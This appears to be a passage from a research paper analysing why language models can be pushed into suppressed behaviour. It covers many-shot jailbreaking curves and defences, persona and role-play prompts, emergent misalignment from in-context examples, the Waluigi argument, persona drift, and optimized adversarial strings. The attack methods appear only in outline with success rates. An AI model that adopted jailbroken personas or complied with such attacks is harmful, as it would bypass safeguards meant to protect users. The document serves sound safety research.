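The fivefold difference is also weak evidence about β because the chat model's prompts used its own markers for chat turns while the base model's used line breaks, and the chat model's behavior depended on that layout. A base model also probably resembles the stand-in more closely from the start, so its divergence has less room to fall, which complicates estimating β from the slope.

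The fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough check on a different model. If the two characters in the personality tests always prefer opposite yes-or-no answers, then q for one character is one minus p for the other. Under this assumption, an example on the Machiavellianism test provides about 0.07 nats in the base model and 0.32 in Instruct, even though K is lower in Instruct. The other two tests show three- to fourfold increases. This agrees with the conjecture, but the result depends heavily on the assumption about q, and small errors in p change it a lot when p is close to 1.

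Differences between behaviors could also produce the pattern that Wolf and colleagues describe. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) found that models learn behaviors faster in preference training when the behaviors are easier to distinguish. The behaviors that post-training suppresses most would then tend to be ones that already had a high β before training.

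Training doesn't seem to affect all characters in the same way. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers change when its prompt assigns it an attribute such as gender. Depending on the models compared, the average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. These attributes aren't ill-behaved characters, and the size of an effect isn't the same as β. Still, if β varies as much, we can infer little about other behaviors or models from a fivefold rise on two behaviors in one model.

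## Many-shot demonstrations and the rate at which evidence accumulates

If post-training only lowers a character's weight, the protection depends on how fast a prompt can raise that weight again. Theorem 1 assumes that each new sentence from the ill-behaved component adds more than β nats of evidence on average, however long the prompt already is. Many-shot studies come closest to measuring this rate. Researchers fill a prompt with n example exchanges in which an assistant shows a suppressed behavior, add a new question, and measure how the probability of the behavior in the answer changes with n.

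Some studies sample answers and count the share that a classifier labels harmful. Others choose a harmful answer in advance and calculate the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The second measure can detect changes in probabilities that are too low for sampling to pick up. If examples raise the probability of a harmful answer from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, the negative logarithm falls from 27.6 to 13.8, although practically every sampled answer is still a refusal.

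### The power law of 2024

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model do what post-training taught it to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the share of harmful answers changed with the number of examples in the prompt. It tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old. On harmful requests, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no tests of traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for all five models. The share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

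Anil and colleagues found that the curves follow a power law. With their exponent renamed d, it is

average of −ln P(harmful answer | n examples) = C · n^(−d) + F

C sets the starting level, d sets how steeply the curve falls, and F is the level it approaches. When F is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Harmless tasks such as quiz questions gave curves of the same form, so Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a larger d, so they learned faster from the examples.

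They also tracked how the curve changed during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither reduced d, so the curve started higher and fell just as steeply. With F at zero, reaching a target level T takes (C/T)^(1/d) examples, so raising C means the attack needs more examples but is still possible. Training the models to respond well to the attack itself also failed to protect them once the prompt was long enough.

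If every example adds the same amount of evidence, a mixture's curve eventually falls faster than a power law. Suppose a character with a weight of 0.001 gains 0.1 nats per example and always gives the harmful answer, while the Assistant never does. The negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer is then 6.8 after one example, 0.98 after 64 and 0.003 after 128. A power law through the first two points would still be at 0.7 after 128 examples. The measured curves therefore seem to count against constant evidence, although they are averages over many questions, and an average of steep curves with different rates can also look like a power law.

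### Examples as evidence and steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, November 2025, revised March 2026) models the log-odds directly. It uses five sets of 1,000 statements from the collection by Perez and colleagues, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The language model answers yes or no when asked whether it would say each statement. The answer that matches the character is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so the model can't match the character by always answering yes.

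Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples and 100 random prompts for each setting. They also steered the model at one layer, and they fitted the results with this equation, given here with new symbols where theirs clash with α and γ:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b + a · m + c · N^q

- p is the probability of the answer that matches the character.
- b is the log prior odds of the character, which is about −ln(1/α) when α is small.
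- m is the strength of the steering, and a is its effect per unit.
- N is the number of examples, and c sets how much evidence they provide.
- q is the exponent. Evidence is constant if q is 1, and each example adds less than the one before if q is between 0 and 1.

In this equation, steering changes the prior and examples add evidence. The equation has only four fitted numbers (a, b, c and q) for the 725 averages from each combination of language model and statement set. Its predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities; the correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and was 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The equation fitted a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, equally well, but that model adopted the characters after only a few examples.

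Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the character becomes more likely than not:

N* = ( −(b + a · m) / c )^(1/q)

For Llama-3.1-8B, these predicted crossing points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones.

This is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve beyond 128 examples. That is because Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues held out two or three neighboring steering strengths in each round and predicted the results from the other strengths, using the same range of 0 to 128 examples throughout.

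The fit also doesn't prove that steering works by changing a prior, because any influence that adds the same amount to the log-odds at every prompt length would fit as well. The equation fails when steering is strong. The effect begins to break down beyond a strength of about 3 for Llama on the three harmful traits, and 1.5 on the other two sets. At high enough strengths, the answers approach fifty-fifty even after a long prompt, whereas a stronger prior should bring them closer to certainty.

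### Prompt lengths when evidence accumulates more slowly

With a constant β, bringing a character to even odds takes about ln(1/α)/β units of text. In the belief-dynamics model without steering, it takes about

( ln(1/α) / c )^(1/q)

examples. If q is one half, this grows with the square of ln(1/α). The table compares three values of q, with c chosen so that a character with a weight of one in a thousand always needs ten examples. The values of q are illustrations, not fitted results.

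| Prior weight α | q = 1 (constant evidence) | q = 0.75 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 43 | 90 |
| 10⁻¹² | 40 | 63 | 160 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 333 | 1,073 | 11,111 |

In the last column, the hundredth example adds only 5% as much evidence as the first. A long enough prompt still exists for any q above zero, as the relaxed condition in Wolf and colleagues' appendix allows, but it may no longer be practical. At 100 tokens per example, the prompt in the bottom row grows from 33,000 tokens with constant evidence to 1.1 million with q at one half, slightly too long for a million-token window.

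Suppressing a character further also protects against an attacker more than Theorem 1 suggests. With constant evidence, the attacker needs ten more examples for every thousandfold cut in α. With q at one half, the attacker needs 30 more for the first such cut in the table, 50 more for the second and 70 more for the third. Larger models may lose some of this protection, since both the Claude 2.0 family and Llama-3.1-70B learned faster from examples than smaller models did.

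### Whether the evidence itself fades

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues took the term N^q from earlier work that had found power laws in how models learn from long prompts, rather than deriving it from how characters differ. Curves of this shape could also arise, in at least two ways, if each demonstration added the same amount of evidence.

Averaging across questions is one reason later examples can seem to add less evidence. Suppose a character starts at log-odds of −6 on every question, and each example adds 1 nat on half of the questions and 0.1 nats on the other half. After 12 examples, the average probability reaches 50%, which is a rise of 6 nats in the log-odds of that average. The next 12 examples raise them by only 0.04 nats, although each example still adds as much as before on every question. The belief-dynamics model, like the power law of 2024, describes averages of this kind.

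The other is a ceiling on the behavior. The equation treats the probability of the matching answer as the character's posterior weight. But if the character gives that answer only 95% of the time, its log-odds can't rise above about 2.9, even as the character's posterior weight approaches 1. In a fit without a ceiling, this could look like fading evidence. Arora and colleagues' Bayesian scaling law keeps the evidence from each demonstration constant and accounts for the ceiling separately.

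If either explanation is right, β could still be constant for individual questions, and some questions would need far fewer examples than the average curve suggests.

Even in a perfect mixture, each new example can also add less evidence than the last if the rest of the mixture adapts to the prompt. Suppose the alternative to the character is a broad range of other characters, whose chances of giving the matching answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Together they give N matching answers in a row with probability 1/(N + 1). If the character always gives the matching answer, the evidence for him is only ln(N + 1), or 4.6 nats after 100 examples. This growth is too slow for Theorem 1, and even for the relaxed condition. But after 100 examples, the other characters, weighted by how well they fit those examples, would also give the matching answer 99% of the time, so an attacker wouldn't need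 the original character.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Bad examples in a prompt might be evidence that the assistant shown there answers everything, or that it is willing to do harm, and the curves from such prompts don't show which. To separate these possibilities, Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, used examples of an assistant helpfully answering harmless questions and examples of it helpfully answering harmful ones. If only general helpfulness mattered, both kinds should have the same effect. If only willingness to do harm mattered, the harmless examples should have no effect, since the Assistant answers harmless questions anyway.

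They tested four models on 1,404 harmful questions. Harmless and harmful examples weren't interchangeable in any of the models. They then kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted the probability p of a harmful answer:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₀ + w₁ · ln(N_harmful + 1) + w₂ · ln(N_harmless + 1)

The last column of the table converts w₂ into the effect of adding 32 harmless examples.

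| Model | w₂ | Odds of a harmful answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B before preference training | +0.092 | 1.38 |

Only the harmful examples seem to affect the finished OLMo model. In Llama and Gemma, harmless examples partly cancel the harmful ones, which Dai and Patel interpret as evidence for a helpful and harmless assistant. The harmful examples came last in these prompts, so the harmless ones didn't weaken their effect by separating them from the final question.

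Before preference training, the OLMo model had learned from written answers but not from comparisons between answers. At that stage, harmless examples made harmful answers more likely. Preference training removed this effect, so it changed what an example counts as evidence for, which a lower prior weight alone wouldn't do.

Many-shot demonstrations don't work on every model. GPT-OSS-20B barely reacted to any mix of up to 128 examples. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained it to resist long series of harmful examples.

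The logarithms in Dai and Patel's equation imply even slower growth than a power law. If w₁ were 1 and the equation held at every length, a character a thousand times rarer would need about a thousand times as many examples. But they chose this form to compare two kinds of examples, so it is weak evidence about how evidence accumulates.

Their results on the order of examples are more informative. With 32 examples of each kind, moving the harmful ones from the start to the end of the prompt raised the share of harmful answers by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order shouldn't matter in a mixture whose components treat the examples as independent. The pattern resembles the results of Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, in which models gave less weight to older evidence.

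Such a discount also weakens a low prior, so it can shorten an attack. If the log-odds shrank by 10% before each new example, a character with a weight of one in a billion would need 14 examples instead of the 30 in the first column of the table of prompt lengths.

Dai and Patel also tested whether models copy a fixed opening phrase from the examples. When the phrase was neutral, Llama used it in 87% of its refusals. It had learned the examples' format without adopting their conduct, which looks more like picking up separate traits than like one character taking over. Gemma almost never copied the phrase when it refused but often did when it complied, which is what we would expect if it were switching between whole characters.

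### Two modes in models that accept images

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of the mixture itself, using models that accept images as well as text. It assumes a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. Each harmful example adds the same amount of evidence on average, a constant rate like β in Theorem 1.

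In tests of seven models with 0, 4, 8 and 12 harmful examples, harmful answers became more common at each step. Almost any theory would predict an increase, so the sizes of the increases are a better test. The table shows them for text-only attacks.

| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4, harmful answers | GPT-5.4, log-odds | Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | −2.11 | 21.5% | −1.30 |
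| 4 | 29.2% | −0.89 | 43.5% | −0.26 |
| 8 | 35.7% | −0.59 | 53.1% | +0.12 |
| 12 | 46.9% | −0.12 | 61.7% | +0.48 |

In GPT-5.4, the first four examples add 1.2 nats to the log-odds of a harmful answer, and the next two groups of four add 0.3 and 0.5. The first group has the largest effect in all seven models. If the harmful mode always complied, the safe mode always refused, and every example provided equal evidence, each group would add the same amount. The smaller later increases could mean that later examples provide less evidence, but they could also occur if the harmful mode often refuses, and four data points per model are too few to distinguish these explanations. The models also gave harmful answers between 11% and 37% of the time without any examples, so these results can't show how evidence accumulates for a character with a starting probability of one in a billion.

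As evidence for two modes, Zhang and colleagues clustered the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts. Two clusters scored better than one, three or four on a standard measure that penalizes extra clusters. This is not surprising, since the prompts were designed to produce both safe and harmful answers. Like the clusters in LLaMA, these don't establish a mixture over whole texts.

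In this picture, safe examples are evidence against the unwanted characters. Adding them to every prompt cut harmful answers to text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53% to 36%, but lowered its general test score from 72.1 to 70.3. When a separate detector selected which prompts got the examples and could also trigger a direct refusal, harmful answers fell to 24% and the test score was 71.5.

### Training that flattens the curve

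The most direct answer to the 2024 finding on fine-tuning is *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), in which Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 texts. Some were long prompts full of bad examples followed by a good final answer, and others were ordinary conversations and harmless learning tasks. They also tested input sanitization, in which the company running the model removes chat-turn markers from the user's text, so that an attacker has to invent substitutes.

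They plotted the logarithm of the average negative log-probability per token against the logarithm of the number of examples. A slope of zero means that more examples don't help the attacker. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning when input sanitization was used both before and after fine-tuning.

| Behavior | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
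| Insulting the user | −0.013 | +0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Answering harmful requests (first dataset) | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

For insults, the starting point stayed the same and the downward slope disappeared. In mixture terms, the training changed the rate at which evidence accumulates but not the prior. For the harmful requests, it changed both. Input sanitization alone also flattened the slopes for all three datasets of harmful requests, but not for insults.

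Fine-tuning nearly eliminated harmful answers at the longest prompts tested, which had 48 examples for most datasets. The model could still learn from harmless examples, an ability Anil and colleagues had worried that protection might damage. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

This contradicts the idea that fine-tuning can only move the curve's starting point, at least for one small model and fairly short prompts, but it doesn't show that the protection holds for longer ones. For the first dataset of harmful requests, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to comply at about 256 examples, or some 32,000 tokens, which is about four times the context window they worked with. Anil and colleagues had also trained against the attack and found that it worked again with longer prompts.

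### A single refusal after the question

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that leaves the weights unchanged and adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's final question. It reduced the rate of harmful answers under the many-shot attack from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 10.2% to 4.5% in GPT-4o. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 63.5% rate was measured with 32 or 64 examples in the attack.) The models' scores on ordinary tasks barely fell, and the two smaller models refused only slightly more harmless requests.

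The added example lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer from Llama by about 3.7 nats. Placed at the start of the prompt, the same example reduces harmful answers only to 58.0% (0.2 nats), and in the middle to 42.5% (0.9 nats). The effect of a change in the prior wouldn't depend on the example's position. So the method adds strong counter-evidence near the end of the prompt, where text has the most influence, and leaves unchanged both the prior and the rate at which the harmful examples add evidence.

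With this example in place, the rate of harmful answers stayed at or below 4.2% in Llama and 3.5% in Qwen as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the protection doesn't weaken with longer attacks. But the attack itself grew only slightly stronger over this range. Without the added example, Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, an increase of only 0.8 nats in log-odds. If the added example lowered the log-odds by a fixed 2.9 nats, those rates would become 1.5% and 3.5%, which is also consistent with the reported results. A long enough prompt could still overcome a fixed reduction if the harmful evidence keeps growing.

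Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning inside the model, similar to the gradient-descent account of in-context learning. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, the model's internal representation of the same harmful question moved steadily from the region for harmful requests toward the region for harmless ones. But their formula averages the examples' effects instead of adding them. If the examples are similar, the average stays about the same no matter how many there are, so the formula doesn't explain why longer prompts work better.

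## Role-play and drift between characters

Many-shot prompts build up weak clues about who is speaking, but a prompt can also name the character directly. Suppose an unwanted character has a weight of one in a million, and a heading that names him as the speaker appears in one in ten texts where he speaks and one in 10 million where he doesn't. The heading provides 13.8 nats of evidence, which multiplies his odds by a million and makes them about even. About 46 demonstrations worth 0.3 nats each would have the same effect.

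This is consistent with Theorem 1 because β is only an average. Limiting prompt length offers little protection against a line this revealing.

A character's name alone is limited evidence of who is speaking, though, because biographers, critics and parodists use it too. The prompt also has to indicate that the next words are the character's own.

In an early study, *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues used GPT-3.5's system message to assign it 90 characters, one at a time, and asked it to comment on countries, religions, professions and other subjects. They ran the experiment in March 2023. A classifier scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured how often the model answered requests for toxic comments instead of declining.

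| Assigned character | Toxicity | Chance of answering a toxic request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% |

Changing "good" to "bad" raised the log-odds of answering by about 4.8 nats. The toxicity scores overstate what a typical user would have seen, because most requests asked for something negative and Deshpande and colleagues kept the worst of five answers. The system message also told the model to copy the character's style, so some of the effect may come from following that instruction rather than inferring who is speaking. The model is now several generations old.

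### Voicing a villain and answering as one

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part defined by its prompt and the conversation so far. Each new turn adds to that definition and can overwrite it, so a user may unintentionally push the chatbot into a different part. They compare the chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor with a script. If a chatbot plays 20 questions and the player asks it to reveal its object, regenerating the reply will sometimes produce a different object that also fits the earlier answers. A mixture of characters would do the same, since each regeneration is a new draw from the posterior.

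In this account the Assistant is also a role, with no true voice underneath it. A model that writes a villain's lines while answering the user as the Assistant still differs from one that answers the user as the villain. Shanahan and colleagues don't make the distinction in these terms, but it fits their framework and is easy to express in a mixture, where a novelist and a villain are separate components. Both make a threat likely, but the novelist may then describe the weather, while the villain keeps threatening.

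A model helping with a novel might write a speech in which a tyrant justifies a massacre. A sentence from that speech might score −1 on its own, although an ordinary novelist could have written it and it gives nobody the means to do harm. If the user then asks for help with a tax form and the model helps, it was only voicing the tyrant.

Now suppose the villain's speech contains working instructions for making a poison. The author may be just as well-meaning, and just as helpful with the tax form afterwards, but anyone can copy the instructions and use them. Distinguishing the author from the character therefore helps predict the rest of the conversation, but not whether a passage is dangerous. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that when a chatbot has access to email or bank accounts, a user tricked into sending real money gets no comfort from learning that the chatbot was playing a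 role.

Their paper is about base models, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the role-play picture. Post-training seems to affect how models voice characters as well as how they answer questions. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play characters at four levels of morality, and the portrayals became steadily less faithful as the characters went from moral paragons to villains. Models with strong safety training did particularly badly.

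### The same bad advice as example and as document

Afonin and colleagues reported in October 2025 that bad examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment, which earlier experiments had produced by fine-tuning. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context. But their prompts both expose the model to harmful text and set it up to continue as the assistant who wrote that text.

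In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 test questions, most of them on other subjects. In one version the advice appeared as an assistant's replies to users, and in the other as excerpts from documents to consult. They repeated this with ten separate sets of advice for each subject.

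The financial advice produced misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when presented as replies than as documents, and the sports advice did so 32 points more often. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions unrelated to finance, danger, medicine or crime. On those questions, the rates for the financial advice were 28.6% with replies and 1.1% with documents. People who labeled a sample of the answers without knowing which version had produced them found a similar gap.

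They then added an instruction to continue in the style and attitude of the preceding text. The instruction raised the misaligned share from 3.9% to 52.3% (3.3 nats in log-odds) when the financial advice appeared as a log of an assistant's answers, and from 0% to 68% when it appeared as documents. Matched tests with sound advice showed that the effect also required the harmful content.

The mixture picture explains this in the same way it explains Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuning results. Unlike a story or a document, an assistant's reply is evidence about which character will answer next. But not every model behaves this way. The gap for financial advice was only 11 points in Grok 4.1, and there was no gap in several other recent models.

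### The Waluigi argument

If the Assistant is only one of many characters a model can play, the model might slip into another without anyone intending it. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit, so the model tends to slip in that direction. The name comes from Nintendo's games, where Waluigi is the nasty counterpart of the good-natured Luigi. Readers on the forum LessWrong challenged every premise of the argument.

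Nardo starts from the idea that a description of a character contains most of the information needed to describe the opposite character. It takes a lot of information to specify what politeness or deceit is, but only about one bit to say whether a character has that trait. Nardo adds that rules often appear in texts where someone breaks them, and that stories pair heroes with villains. This argument depends on such texts being common in the training data, and on a model extending the pattern to rules it has never seen.

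One reader objected that OpenAI's training had made rude behavior harder to elicit, and that the rare successes drew more attention. A later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, argued that if a property is simple and both it and its opposite are already in the training text, training for it won't make the opposite easier to elicit. For example, a base model's training text includes plenty of rude people, so the model can imitate them without first being trained to be polite. The evidence mostly favors the critics. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the chat model was harder to push into bad answers than its base model, and the models with the most safety training are among the worst at playing villains. The idea that training for a property makes its opposite easier to elicit is more plausible for an unusual property that the model barely represented before that training.

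Nardo's next premise is that a bad character can pose as a good one for a while. Training then can't remove the villains who hide, because they give the answers that trainers reward. This assumes that the training text contains many deceivers who keep up the act for a long time, and that they carry over into the Assistant's role. One reader replied that training can only strengthen characters who influence the answers during training. Another pointed out that a villain who slips now and then is penalized each time, so he also becomes less likely. Nardo had claimed that training selects for hidden villains. Korbak and colleagues' formula suggests instead that training neither favors nor removes a villain who never slips during training, because he earns the same rewards as a good character and the odds between them stay the same.

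The third premise is that good characters rarely pose as bad ones. Nardo pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which turned from polite to hostile in some published conversations and, according to Nardo, never turned back. Readers answered that fiction has many gruff heroes with kind hearts and villains who reform, and that Bing did sometimes return to its normal manner. Nardo replied that good characters in disguise have little weight, and that a convincing double agent would give the forbidden answer anyway. That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't make the change permanent, because a good character pretending to be bad can stop pretending.

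### Whether a mixture drifts one way

Nardo concluded from these premises that the bad character eventually takes control in a long conversation. A single bad line rules out the good character, but the bad character may be pretending to be good, so good lines never rule it out.

The best objection is a small calculation from the discussion. In it, the good character always writes A, and the bad one writes A or B with equal probability. Each A doubles the odds of the good character, and a single B rules it out. If the two start at even odds, the chance that a B ever appears never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts. Since a mixture in effect picks its character at the start, the chance of an eventual switch can't exceed the bad character's prior weight. If that weight is one in a billion, at most one conversation in a billion would switch to the bad character without some push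 from the user.

Other readers defended Nardo by pointing out that models have limited memory. If the model sees only the last ten answers, the bad character's weight never drops below 1 in 1,025, because the model can see at most ten As. A B then turns up about once in 2,050 answers. If the bad character writes only Bs after his first B, the model stays in that character. Nardo agreed that memory was the important point but conceded that the switch isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

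This defense depends heavily on the numbers it assumes. If the window holds 100 answers instead of ten, the average wait for a B is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ answers. The defense also requires the villain to stay openly bad once exposed, although Nardo says, in discussing Bing, that rude people are sometimes polite. If the villain keeps choosing between A and B at random, a run of ten As comes after about 2,046 answers on average. By then the last B has left the window and the good character's weight is back to 1,024 in 1,025, so the model drifts in both directions at almost the same rate.

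### Long conversations

Chatbots drift away from the Assistant in some conversations. *The Assistant Axis* reports that, in conversations of up to 15 turns, Qwen 3 32B drifted most when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI, and hardly at all when coding or writing. Coding sessions can be much longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 of them, including one with 9,643 steps, and found that some models' tone and statements about their identity changed substantially. Some changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely changed.

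The drift in *ContextEcho* persisted through context compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a session to save space. But a single "anchor" meant to restore the intended role brought back most of the Assistant's manner. The drift changed the Assistant's manner and self-description, but no malicious character took over.

Models also drift from an assigned character toward the Assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and held conversations of more than 100 rounds with each. The characters included HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the vampire Lestat. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers tested the model's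 personality, its ability to follow instructions and its response to unsafe questions.

The characters faded, especially when the user made ordinary requests. Scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model with no character assigned. At first, models playing a character answered unsafe questions more often than models without one, but they refused more of these questions as the conversation went on, until the difference largely disappeared. In the interviews, they also began to refuse more harmless questions. Every conversation fit well within the model's context window, so running out of memory did not cause these changes.

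Characters wouldn't easily fade like this in a perfect mixture. Once a character has most of the weight, its replies should be further evidence for it, just as refusals are evidence for the well-behaved component in Theorem 3. Ordinary requests might be evidence for the Assistant, which would explain why the characters faded faster during those requests, but they faded in the interviews too.

For a model to return to the Assistant, the evidence in the prompt has to fade while the preference for the Assistant, which is stored in the weights, stays as strong as before. Discounting old evidence, as models seemed to do with coin flips, isn't enough to explain this, because that discount also weakened the prior and so would leave a model undecided between two characters. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, proposed by Li and colleagues in 2024 after they saw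 models drift from their instructions within eight rounds. As a conversation grows, the model pays less attention to the system message at its start. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) uses a design that could test this, in which a character is no longer in the system message but remains in the conversation.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the related idea that a model talking without a human partner settles into the manner its training reinforced most. For most chatbots that would be some version of the Assistant, the opposite of what Nardo predicted.

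These studies are good evidence that drift can go in either direction. The direction seems to depend on the recent text and on how far the model has already moved from its default. However, the characters that faded in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment had been assigned by a single message at the start. Nardo had in mind a chatbot that turns hostile on its own and whose hostile replies are still in the conversation. None of these experiments tested whether ordinary requests would bring such a chatbot back to its default.

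## Elicitation results that do not assume a mixture

If a model's output distribution has no ill-behaved component with a fixed weight, Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee a prompt that brings out bad behavior, but such a prompt might still exist. Some researchers have argued that one almost always does, using premises that don't involve characters or components.

### Reaching a chosen next token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply control theory, the branch of engineering that studies which states a machine can reach with the inputs available. They place a prompt of up to k tokens before a fixed passage of text. The prompt can be any string of tokens, including nonsense. The model continues the passage, always choosing the most probable next token. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model write it.

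Their theorem gives a condition under which an output can't be reached. It covers one self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The layer's output is a sum of contributions from the passage and from the prompt. If the passage's contribution points partly away from the desired output, the prompt has to cancel that part, and each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount. So no prompt of k tokens works if, at any position i in the passage,

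‖Yᵢ‖ > k · Gᵢ

‖Yᵢ‖ is the size of the part to be canceled, measured with no prompt present. Gᵢ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the largest allowed size of a token's internal representation. The right side grows with k, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs as prompts get longer. When the inequality fails, the output may or may not be reachable, so the theorem doesn't prove that an attack exists. It also can't certify that a whole model is safe, because it covers only this layer of the transformer.

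The evidence that short prompts are powerful comes from experiments on three 2023 models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. Bhargava and colleagues took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each, and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the target the most probable next token.

| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | over 97% in all three models |
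| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | over 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The true shares could be higher, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

In Theorem 1, a rarer component needs a longer prompt, but single tokens didn't follow this pattern. Among the targets that the search reached in the last test, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones did, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Probability still affected whether the search succeeded. In Falcon-7b, the search reached 89% of the top 75 tokens.

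### From one token to a whole answer

A prompt that makes "Sure" the most likely first word doesn't determine whether instructions or a refusal will follow. To produce a particular 20-token sentence, a single prompt has to make each token the most probable one given the tokens before it. In their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues used a separate prompt for each target token, and they left longer outputs to future work.

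The high rates for single tokens can't extend to all longer texts. A model that always takes the most probable token gives one output per prompt. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens but 2 × 10⁹⁶ texts of 20 tokens, so these prompts can reach only about one in 10⁴⁸ of the texts. This limit offers a developer little protection, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish and an attacker needs only one of many harmful answers.

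In a mixture of characters, one token could matter a great deal. If an obliging character is the only one who would open with "Sure", then that character would write the rest of any answer that begins that way. But the single-token experiments didn't test whether models behave this way after a nonsense prompt.

### Strings that no character would write

The near-gibberish strings that can make chat models comply with harmful requests come from similar searches. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) post-trained a chat model with direct preference optimization and tested it on 100 harmful requests. It complied with none of them when asked directly, but with 47% when the prompt included an optimized string. The three most successful automated methods that write readable prompts achieved 44%, 50% and 61%, and jailbreaks written by people achieved 18%.

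A readable jailbreak can suggest that a different character is speaking, for example by describing a world without ethical rules. But a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, which suggests no other character, worked for nearly half of the requests. So not all elicitation is inference about who is speaking, at least in any sense a reader would recognize.

Someone who defends the mixture picture can reply that Bayes' rule needs only the ratio P₋(x)/P₊(x), which gibberish has too. But the ratio would have to be enormous. Rearranging the formula for the posterior weight w(x) gives

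P₋(x) / P(x) = w(x) / α

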